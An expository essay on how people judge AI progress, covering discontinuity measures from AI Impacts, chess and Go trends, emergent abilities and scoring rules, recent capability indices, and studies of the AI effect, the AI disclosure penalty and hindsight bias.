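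A model can avoid the problem by first writing the word out with the letters separated, which makes each letter its own chunk, or by writing a line of code to count them. Current models that reason in steps or run code usually get "strawberry" right, but the question is so famous that they may also have memorized the answer, as with Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Less familiar examples are a better test. In August 2025, users found that the newly released GPT-5 sometimes counted three b's in "blueberry". The models in *Artificial Effort* were still weak at counting zeros in 2026.

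### Trust in an answer and forecasts of future ability

Jakesch's readers and the judges in the Turing tests decided who had written a text, and Steyvers's participants decided whether an answer was right. None of these experimenters asked participants to predict when machines would gain new abilities.

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked parents how likely Dewey was to answer a randomly chosen parenting question correctly, and the strange replies lowered this estimate too. Strange replies therefore lower people's expectations of answers they haven't seen, at least from the same system on the same subject. The companion video changed beliefs about what models in general can do, including reasoning, but only for the models available at the time.

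People's forecasts of what machines will be able to do also depend on how fast they think machines improve, and fluent language could raise or lower that estimate. Someone who thinks a fluent model already understands what it writes may expect machines to gain the remaining abilities soon. Others may see the same model miscount the letters in "strawberry" and decide that its fluency is a trick and that real progress has hardly begun.

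The surveys of AI researchers can't show which of these is more common. The dates researchers predicted moved about twelve years earlier after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT was both more capable than earlier systems and better at writing. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing two groups the same right and wrong answers, one in polished prose and the other in clumsy prose, and asking both groups what year a machine will manage some harder task.

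Knowing about the ELIZA effect doesn't remove the difficulty of separating what a model can do from how well it writes. Hofstadter had warned about the effect for decades when newer language models shook his core beliefs in 2023. He may have been responding to the models' abilities, their fluency, or both, and we can't tell which from his change of mind alone.

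## Whether breakthroughs were sudden or gradual

A breakthrough can surprise people even if machines have been improving steadily. Several things can increase suddenly, though they don't always do so together: the ability of the best system, the score on a published test, the public's access to the system, and the attention people pay to it.

The public learned of AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui about three months after the match, and attention peaked only when the program played Lee Sedol. Similarly, the best published MATH score jumped to 50% on the day in 2022 when Google published the result for Minerva, a model it had trained earlier.

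### Sizing a jump

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has also studied how often past technologies progressed in jumps. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a series has been gaining 2 points a year and then leaps 20 points at once, it has jumped ten years. If some time passes between the two measurements, we subtract the progress we would have expected anyway:

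$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{old value}}{\text{earlier gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

AI Impacts calls a jump a substantial *discontinuity* if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if it falls clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

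Whether a breakthrough looks sudden depends on the shape we assume for the trend before it. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Compared with a straight or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along a curve steeper than either, and by that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

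Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in explosive strength on any reasonable scale. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The jump equals 3 million years of earlier progress if we assume equal gains each year, and about 5,600 years if we assume strength doubled at regular intervals.

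### How common jumps are

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts study, identifies ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Another five events caused robust discontinuities equal to ten to a hundred years of progress. Of the 38 trends studied, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

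That share is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases that looked likely to be jumps (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). It began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four of them, or 8%, would turn out to have a large, robust jump, though its author thought even this might be too high.

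Even in AI Impacts' sample, large, robust jumps made up only about 14% of total progress in an average trend. This fits the economist Robin Hanson's argument, in Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*, that big lumps of innovation are rare and most value comes from many small ones. Hanson made the argument in a dispute with Yudkowsky about Go.

Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue.

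### Chess

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win, on average, this share of the available points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The share is 50% for equal players and 91% for a player with a lead of 400 points.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the top program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The most notable jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when the list's organisers also moved some programs to faster computers. The list compares programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out special machines such as Deep Blue.

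This steady progress required much faster growth in computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' ratings rose by about 38 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, enough to score 80% against the weaker version.

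Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength to computing power. That figure is probably too high, because programmers were also improving their methods over the same decades, and it is hard to separate the effects of two causes that grow together. The researchers also cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994.

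People also disagree about whether to call the progress linear or exponential. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used the linear rise in Elo ratings to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms can produce slower improvement in what AI does. Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. Both descriptions fit the Elo formula, because every 400 points gained multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

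Programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to above the best human rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That period runs from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. The 1957 rating comes from a graph by Moravec with no stated source. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win a six-game match without being the stronger player overall. The 49 years roughly fit the trend of 38 points a year, at which a program would need 55 years to gain the 2,082 points between a beginner and the highest rating any person has reached.

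### The 2012 advance in image recognition

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs, with five guesses for each. The winning program got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% wrong in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the jump on three scales:

| Scale | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Jump |
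|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the last two more plausible, because reducing an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than reducing one from 50% to 49%. All three jumps are under ten years, but their sizes are very uncertain because the earlier trend consists of just two contests. If the 2011 winner had got 24.2% wrong instead of 25.8%, the jump on the first scale would have been about one year.

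Later results suggest that AlexNet began a period of faster progress and was not a single leap. The winner's errors fell by 9% in 2011 and by 36% in 2012. By 2015 a later network had an error rate of 4.5%, so errors had kept falling by about 35% a year. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan attributes the timing to graphics chips, which the breakthrough needed and which people only began to use for AI around then.

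Machines passed quickly through the range of human performance at classifying images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that they took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. Both human standards are rough, because the untrained one is the median score of five people (the researchers and some friends) and the trained one is the score of a single person who had practised on the categories.

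### Go

Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance, from some time before 1987 until 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They crossed the last part of that range much faster than the rest, and people still disagree about how abrupt that was.

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to estimate how large an advance AlphaGo was. He measured strength in handicap stones, the extra stones given to a weaker player. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to more computing power. On this measure, the first AlphaGo was roughly on trend.

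The versions that followed were not. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without any human games and was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano first put it five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected that stones might be a measure somebody had picked with hindsight to make progress look smooth, and said that the obvious measure was Elo. Christiano replied that the graph he had used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation:

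1. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012.
2. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress.
3. It had taken five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead.
4. More computing power during play explained at least two of those years, and ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences.

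His final guess was "probably 10 years ahead".

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the match with Lee, Brundage gives reasons to be less impressed by the early version of AlphaGo. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more computing power than any earlier Go program was known to use. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than its best rivals. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. Brundage adds that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off.

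Computing power can't explain the whole lead, though. At the old pace, programs would have gained 1,000 points between 2012 and 2017, so AlphaGo Zero was 2,200 points above the trend. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points in Go. At that rate, computing power would have had to grow by a factor of $10^{2200/246}$, or nearly a billion, to account for the lead by itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, reports that AlphaGo Zero played on four specialised chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee, although its training took a great deal of computing.

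Progress in Go programs is therefore best described as an acceleration over about two years. More hardware and a bigger team explain much of the first part, and better training explains most of the rest. By the end, Go programs were about ten years ahead of the old trend, which is the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. They gained most of this lead after the match that made AlphaGo famous.

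### Emergent abilities

Developers of language models found that text prediction improved smoothly as they made models larger and trained them with more computing power. Particular skills seemed to improve less regularly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and his colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

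Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Scores rose sharply once the models reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The next larger version had 175 billion, so the results could not show how scores changed between those two sizes.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a task has $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, then its chance of getting everything right is $p^n$. On a 20-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% gives

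$$0.90^{20} \approx 12\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

An all-or-nothing score jumps by 70 points, while a score that gives credit for each correct step rises by 9.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow only look sudden because of how answers are scored. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option above all the others. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported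 any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets one question in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so researchers may conclude that it has no ability.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because some abilities also appeared suddenly on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

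Later work supports part of each side's case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text, regardless of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then they improved. This happened even with a smoother score, so the scoring rule doesn't explain every threshold. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a threshold can sometimes be predicted. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used this to predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

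Some changes inside a network are abrupt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a short period early in training when language models develop parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. During the same period, the models become much better at using the text they are given. Users never see this jump because it happens long before a company releases the model.

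Schaeffer's argument is strongest as a claim about ability. The jumps may still matter to users, who may have no use for partly correct answers. If a company needs all 20 steps of a calculation to be right, a model that succeeds 12% of the time is nearly worthless to it, but one that succeeds 82% of the time may be worth paying for.

### Why smooth progress can still surprise people

The score that people watch can stay near zero for years while the ability behind it improves. In this invented example, a model's errors on each step halve every year:

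| Year | Errors per step | Gets all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

Errors per step fell at the same rate throughout, but an observer who sees only the last column will think that almost nothing happened in the first two years. The score rose by about 1.1 points in the second year and 11 in the third, so by AI Impacts' formula the third year brought a jump of nearly nine years. On a logarithmic scale, the same scores wrongly suggest that progress slowed, since they rose about 300-fold in the second year and only tenfold in the third.

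Progress in transport has surprised people in a similar way. Grace notes that the first aeroplane was about as fast as the ocean liners of its day, but planes couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When they first crossed, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though the speed and range of planes had been rising for years. Grace thinks people could have foreseen a later jump, when missiles first crossed the ocean, by following the speed of rockets.

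AI developers can do something similar by measuring progress on a finer scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The company extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which changed more regularly than the rate itself. The report also says some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

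### ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, access and attention jumped far more than ability. ChatGPT was built on a type of model called GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had finished training early that year. Jan Leike, then a researcher at the company, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before the release. ChatGPT was easier to use because OpenAI had trained it further to hold a conversation, and it was free to anyone who opened an account.

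Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. In February 2023 Reuters reported that the bank UBS estimated it had reached 100 million monthly users in January. A person who first used a language model that winter saw several years of progress at once, while someone who had used each version of GPT-3 saw a moderate improvement.

A jump in attention may explain part of the shift in AI researchers' forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Those who had never tried the earlier models had good reason to change their minds, since the attention brought them evidence they had missed.

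Public attention is a poor guide to the size of a technical advance in other fields too. Grace found that people often consider an innovation important even when the data show no discontinuity. Penicillin, for example, produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Economic effects can also come long after both the ability and the attention. Narayanan points out that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

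### Current trends

The two best-known measures of overall progress in language models both show faster improvement in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

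Estimates from later in 2026 are less extreme. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both put the doubling time at about four months, though the institute measured the horizon for 80% success. The shortest period also contains the fewest models, so one or two unusually good ones can change the estimate considerably.

METR has also revised its estimates. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes when it introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. These changes are small compared with the growth since 2019, but large enough to look like several months of progress. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so in May METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The tasks might therefore not show a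 sudden tenfold improvement in a later model.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. It can therefore still measure progress after models reach top scores on individual benchmarks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

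In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024, rising from 8 points a year to roughly 15. A later update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra, it was about 16. So the index shows one change of pace, followed by steady progress.

A change of pace can have as large an effect as a jump. An extra 7 points a year for almost two and a half years adds up to about 17 points, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate. A sound forecast made in early 2024 by extending the trend would now be about two years behind actual progress, even though no single model had made a jump that large.

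METR and Epoch AI both find faster progress from about the same time, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and developers have concentrated their training on tasks of that kind.

### What would count as a true discontinuity

AI Impacts' threshold of ten years suits slow technologies better than fast ones. With a doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply a time horizon by about 400,000. To meet the threshold, the successor to a model with a 16-hour horizon would have to complete tasks that take a person more than 3,000 years of full-time work. On Epoch AI's index, ten years of progress at the current rate is 150 points, more than three times the gain from GPT-4 to Astra.

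A jump equal to two years of progress would be a more useful threshold for language models. On the index, a single new model would have to score about 30 points above the previous best, almost twice the gain between GPT-5 and Astra. The series should also have several years of earlier data. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't qualify because they were only months old when scores rose sharply.

The jump should also remain when researchers use a different reasonable scale or give credit for partly correct answers, and it should appear on related tests the developer wasn't aiming at. If a company spent a hundred times as much on the model as on its last one, the jump in what machines can do may still be real. But forecasters could have expected some of it if they had known about the spending, as with AlphaGo's processors.

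It is harder to find out whether the ability itself arrived suddenly. A company may test dozens of unfinished versions before it releases a finished one, so steady progress inside the company can look like a jump to outsiders. Dated scores for the unfinished versions would settle the question, but companies rarely publish them.

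## Experiments on how people revise their views after a breakthrough

People who agree about what a machine did, and about how sudden it was, can still draw different conclusions from it. Someone who thought in 2015 that Go was safe for another ten years could have responded to AlphaGo's victory in at least four ways. They could:

- expect machines to master similar tasks, such as other strategy games, sooner than before
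- change their theory of what makes tasks hard, for example by giving up the idea that a machine needs rules a person can state
- decide that Go had never required intelligence
- come to believe that they had expected the result all along

People can combine these responses, which affect forecasts differently. Anyone who moves a date or changes a theory now expects something new, but someone who reclassifies Go or misremembers their own forecast may still expect exactly what they did before.

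A change of theory can also reach much further than a change of date. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that machines can do only what people can write rules for, and gives 20% to the theory that they can learn from examples. She thinks an early win at Go has a 5% chance under the rules theory and a 50% chance under the learning theory. After the win, her belief in the rules theory should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

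If driverless taxis have a 10% chance of arriving within ten years under the rules theory and a 60% chance under the learning theory, her forecast should rise from 20% to 46%. An observer who brought forward the expected dates only for tasks similar to Go would have left the forecast at 20%, because driving looks nothing like Go.

AI researchers' forecast dates moved earlier after ChatGPT's release, and members of forecasting panels have revised their views in both directions. None of them had to say whether they had changed their theory. Experimenters have paid more attention to reclassification and misremembering than to changes of theory.

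### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is people's tendency to stop counting the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once AI researchers have solved it. In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described this as an "odd paradox" that leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the effect in 2002, saying that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as "just computation".

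Turing anticipated something like the AI effect in a 1948 report, which Gonçalves (2025) quotes in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. Turing wrote that two people may disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. Gonçalves thinks this is partly why Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, since experts would explain away the machine's performance. Gonçalves calls the AI effect the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, in which people attribute too much intelligence to a machine.

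McCorduck and Brooks were describing what they had noticed over the years, and a sceptic who dismisses a breakthrough is easier to remember than one who is impressed by it.

The social psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for the effect in five studies with 5,111 participants. They got the idea from conversations about AlphaGo, which tended to turn to whatever AI could not yet do, according to Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. They began with 20 human attributes:

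| Type | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | logic, language, memory, calculation, communication, following rules, predicting the future, telling faces apart, hearing sounds, feeling heat and cold |
| Distinctive to humans | love, happiness, desires, beliefs, morality, spirituality, culture, humour, personality, relationships |

To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20 attributes, by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the distinctive ones.

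In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin used the remaining studies to test other explanations. One examined whether the effect came from treating something nonhuman like a person, and another whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect. The effect may still be small, because with 400 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

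The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but participants who had read about AI rated logic and language as no less essential than other participants did. Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, but it differs from McCorduck's paradox, in which people withdraw credit from an ability once machines acquire it. In these studies, people kept valuing the shared abilities and placed more value on the other abilities.

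The studies also measured what people call essential to being human, which is different from what they think machines will do. No participant gave a date or a probability. A person could rate love as more essential after reading about AI and also expect machines to take over her job sooner. Some participants may not have changed any belief. The article about AI may instead have changed what they were comparing people with, much as someone who has just read about Paris will probably describe London differently from someone who has just read about a fishing village.

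In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin point out that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who now joke with a chatbot every day might no longer class a sense of humour as distinctively human. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing outside the laboratory, but he and Santoro ask in their summary whether regular users still feel threatened.

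A later study found what seems to be the opposite change. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about the ability to act and the ability to feel, before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated both abilities higher in themselves but considered them less unique to humans. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because an attribute such as breathing can be essential to humans without being unique to them. But together the two results make it hard to claim that people react to capable machines simply by defining humanity more narrowly.

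### The penalty for machine-made writing

Reclassification should also show up in how people judge a machine's work. If readers give a story less credit after learning that a machine wrote it, the words can't explain the drop, because they haven't changed.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a poem or a piece of fiction, usually by ChatGPT. The researchers randomly told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Readers who were told an AI was the author generally gave lower ratings for qualities such as creativity and enjoyment, by an average of 6.2% according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. A few experiments found no clear penalty on some or all measures.

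The researchers then tried repeatedly to make the penalty disappear:

| What they changed | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| Poetry or prose, first or third person, emotional tone, human or nonhuman characters | No consistent change |
| Asking readers to judge coherence instead of artistry | No clear change |
| Having readers first study an article on AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities | No clear change |
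| Giving the AI human features such as a name and a gender | Larger in one experiment, no clear change in four others |
| Saying that a person wrote the piece with AI as a tool | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

The experiments on human features show why it helps to repeat a surprising result. One experiment suggested that a humanlike AI annoyed readers more, but the difference disappeared when the researchers ran it twice more with similar or stronger descriptions.

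The last experiment used prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Readers rated these 0.39 points lower whether they were told that an AI had written them or that a person had used AI. Poor machine writing therefore can't explain the lower ratings. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Raj's warning that the experiments don't measure how good AI writing is, since the text never varied.

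Raj and colleagues think readers rate machine writing lower because they find it less authentic. Ratings of authenticity accounted for this penalty in every experiment that included them. In two experiments they also measured whether readers felt AI threatened their identity, which did not account for the penalty. That counts somewhat against the idea that people mark machines down to protect their sense of being special. However, Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, reports four experiments on art in which the penalty was larger among people who believed only humans can be creative. Magni, Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, propose a simpler reason, that people assume a machine made less effort.

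It is reasonable to care about effort and authenticity, so a reader may mark down a machine's story while knowing that machines write well. Similarly, most people value a jumper hand-knitted by a grandmother more than an identical one from a factory, without doubting that factories can knit. The article about AI's abilities left the penalty roughly unchanged, which suggests that doubts about ability are not the main cause.

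People's ratings may also differ from how they act. In an experiment with 654 participants, Martin Abel of Bowdoin College found the usual lower ratings for a story with an AI label. But participants who saw that label spent as long reading the story, and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it, as those who thought a person had written it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

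### Hindsight bias

People can also fail to be surprised because they misjudge what they would have expected. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his classic paper from 1975, describes the standard way to measure it. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. The experiment then works as follows:

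1. Four groups each learn that a different one of these outcomes really happened. A fifth group learns nothing about the outcome.
2. Everyone estimates how likely each outcome was. In one version, the informed groups have to answer as they would have done without knowing the result.
3. The researcher compares each informed group's estimate for "its" outcome with the fifth group's estimate for the same outcome.

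At most one of the four informed groups can have heard the truth, so they can't all have good reason to find the outcome they were told likely. For example, if the uninformed group's estimates for the four outcomes add up to 100%, and each informed group puts its own outcome 10 points higher, the informed groups' estimates add up to 140%, even though only one of the outcomes can have happened.

Fischhoff found that people rated an outcome as more likely when he told them it had happened, whether or not it really had. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account had mattered, and were largely unaware that what he told them had influenced their judgement.

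Another design tests how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, Fischhoff asked people for the odds of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trip, he asked them to recall their answers. Shotton reports in *I knew it all along* that they remembered giving much higher odds to the events that happened than they actually had.

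FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The successful attempt used the version in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome.

No one appears to have published an experiment on hindsight bias about AI milestones. The nearest thing is an anecdote in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, where a forecaster writes that he had missed important features of recent AI progress, felt that he could have seen them coming, and wondered whether that feeling was hindsight bias.

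The experiment would be easy to run because forecasting contests already have thousands of dated predictions on record. Organisers could ask participants in the 2022 tournament to recall what chance they had given a machine of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, then compare their answers with the record. They could also copy the Gurkha design by describing an obscure benchmark and telling some people that machines had mastered it within a year and others that machines had failed.

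If the bias applies to AI, it would make people learn too little from a breakthrough. Suppose a forecaster gave an event an 8% chance and, after it happens, remembers having said 30%. On the logarithmic scale used to score the Olympiad forecasts, her penalty is 3.6 bits, but she will think it is 1.7, so she will see less reason to question the theory behind her forecast. People can guard against this by writing down their forecasts and reasons, as Steinhardt did.

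Not every change of view after the event is a bias, though. Someone who now knows how AlphaGo learned can reasonably say that its victory was likely, given the methods DeepMind had. But she would be mistaken to say she had thought so in 2015 if she hadn't.

### Moving the goalposts

People who believe in machine intelligence often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The charge runs roughly like this:

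1. The sceptics accepted a task as a test of intelligence before any machine could do it.
2. A machine then did it.
3. The sceptics now deny that the task needs intelligence.
4. So they are protecting their conclusion from the evidence.

In many cases the sceptics had never accepted the test. Gonçalves writes that Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test. In 1949 two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, a philosopher who wrote about skills that people can't put into words, dismissed chess because it follows rules. They demanded a command of language instead. If they had repeated this objection after Deep Blue's victory, it would have sounded like an excuse, even though they had first made it when no machine could play chess well.

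A group of sceptics can also seem to move the goalposts when no member has changed their own standard. Suppose a third of them would accept chess as proof of intelligence, a third conversation and a third original mathematics. Once a machine wins at chess, the first third stop arguing, and the public hears from the people who want conversation. Once a machine can converse, only those who want mathematics are left.

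*Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a related distinction about the phrase "That's not really AI, that's just...". A speaker may have always reserved the word "AI" for general intelligence, or may have changed what they count as AI by withdrawing the word from a particular system after getting used to it.

Some people clearly accepted a test and later rejected it. Hofstadter had tied winning at chess to general intelligence, and the designers of the Winograd challenge had described in advance what a pass would mean. Their defence is that they learned only from the solution that a machine could pass the test without the ability it was meant to measure.

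People can be right to stop using a task as a test of intelligence after a machine succeeds at it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that most AI research follows Minsky's definition, by which AI makes machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, which leaves open whether the machine needs intelligence to do them. A person who plays chess at Kasparov's level has almost certainly learned to do many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of a person's other abilities. Deep Blue, however, could only play chess. Anyone who had expected a champion chess program to hold a conversation learned from Deep Blue that a machine can have one ability without the other.

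But people can give the same reply after every success, because every program works somehow, and once we know how, we can say that it is "just" doing that. If knowing the mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, a full account of the brain would rule it out in people too. Monin made a similar complaint to Simmons about critics who dismiss AI as mimicry and pattern matching, since people also learn by imitation.

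A revised judgement is justified only if a test could show it to be wrong. If a machine passed by using a shortcut, it should fail when the shortcut is removed. A critic who attributes a system's success on Winograd schemas to clues in the wording should drop the objection if the system also does well on new sentences without those clues. If the critic can't name any task that would reveal the supposed lack of understanding, nobody can test the objection.

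It also helps to name the replacement test, and say what a pass would show, before a machine passes it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a formal definition of intelligence and introduces Chollet's grid puzzles as a benchmark. It criticises the Turing test for leaving the decision to human judges who have no clear definition. Outsiders can use the published definition to ask whether a later, harder set of puzzles still measures the same thing or was chosen only because machines fail at it. They could not make that comparison if a critic had said only that the next test must be "harder".

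Turing also named some exclusions in advance. In a 1951 lecture, he said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form its makers had planned. By that standard, a critic can refuse to count ELIZA, which used prepared replies, without changing the criteria afterwards. GPT-4.5 is harder to judge because it learned language from general text, but the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona for the test. It is unclear from Turing's remark whether such coaching counts as cheating.

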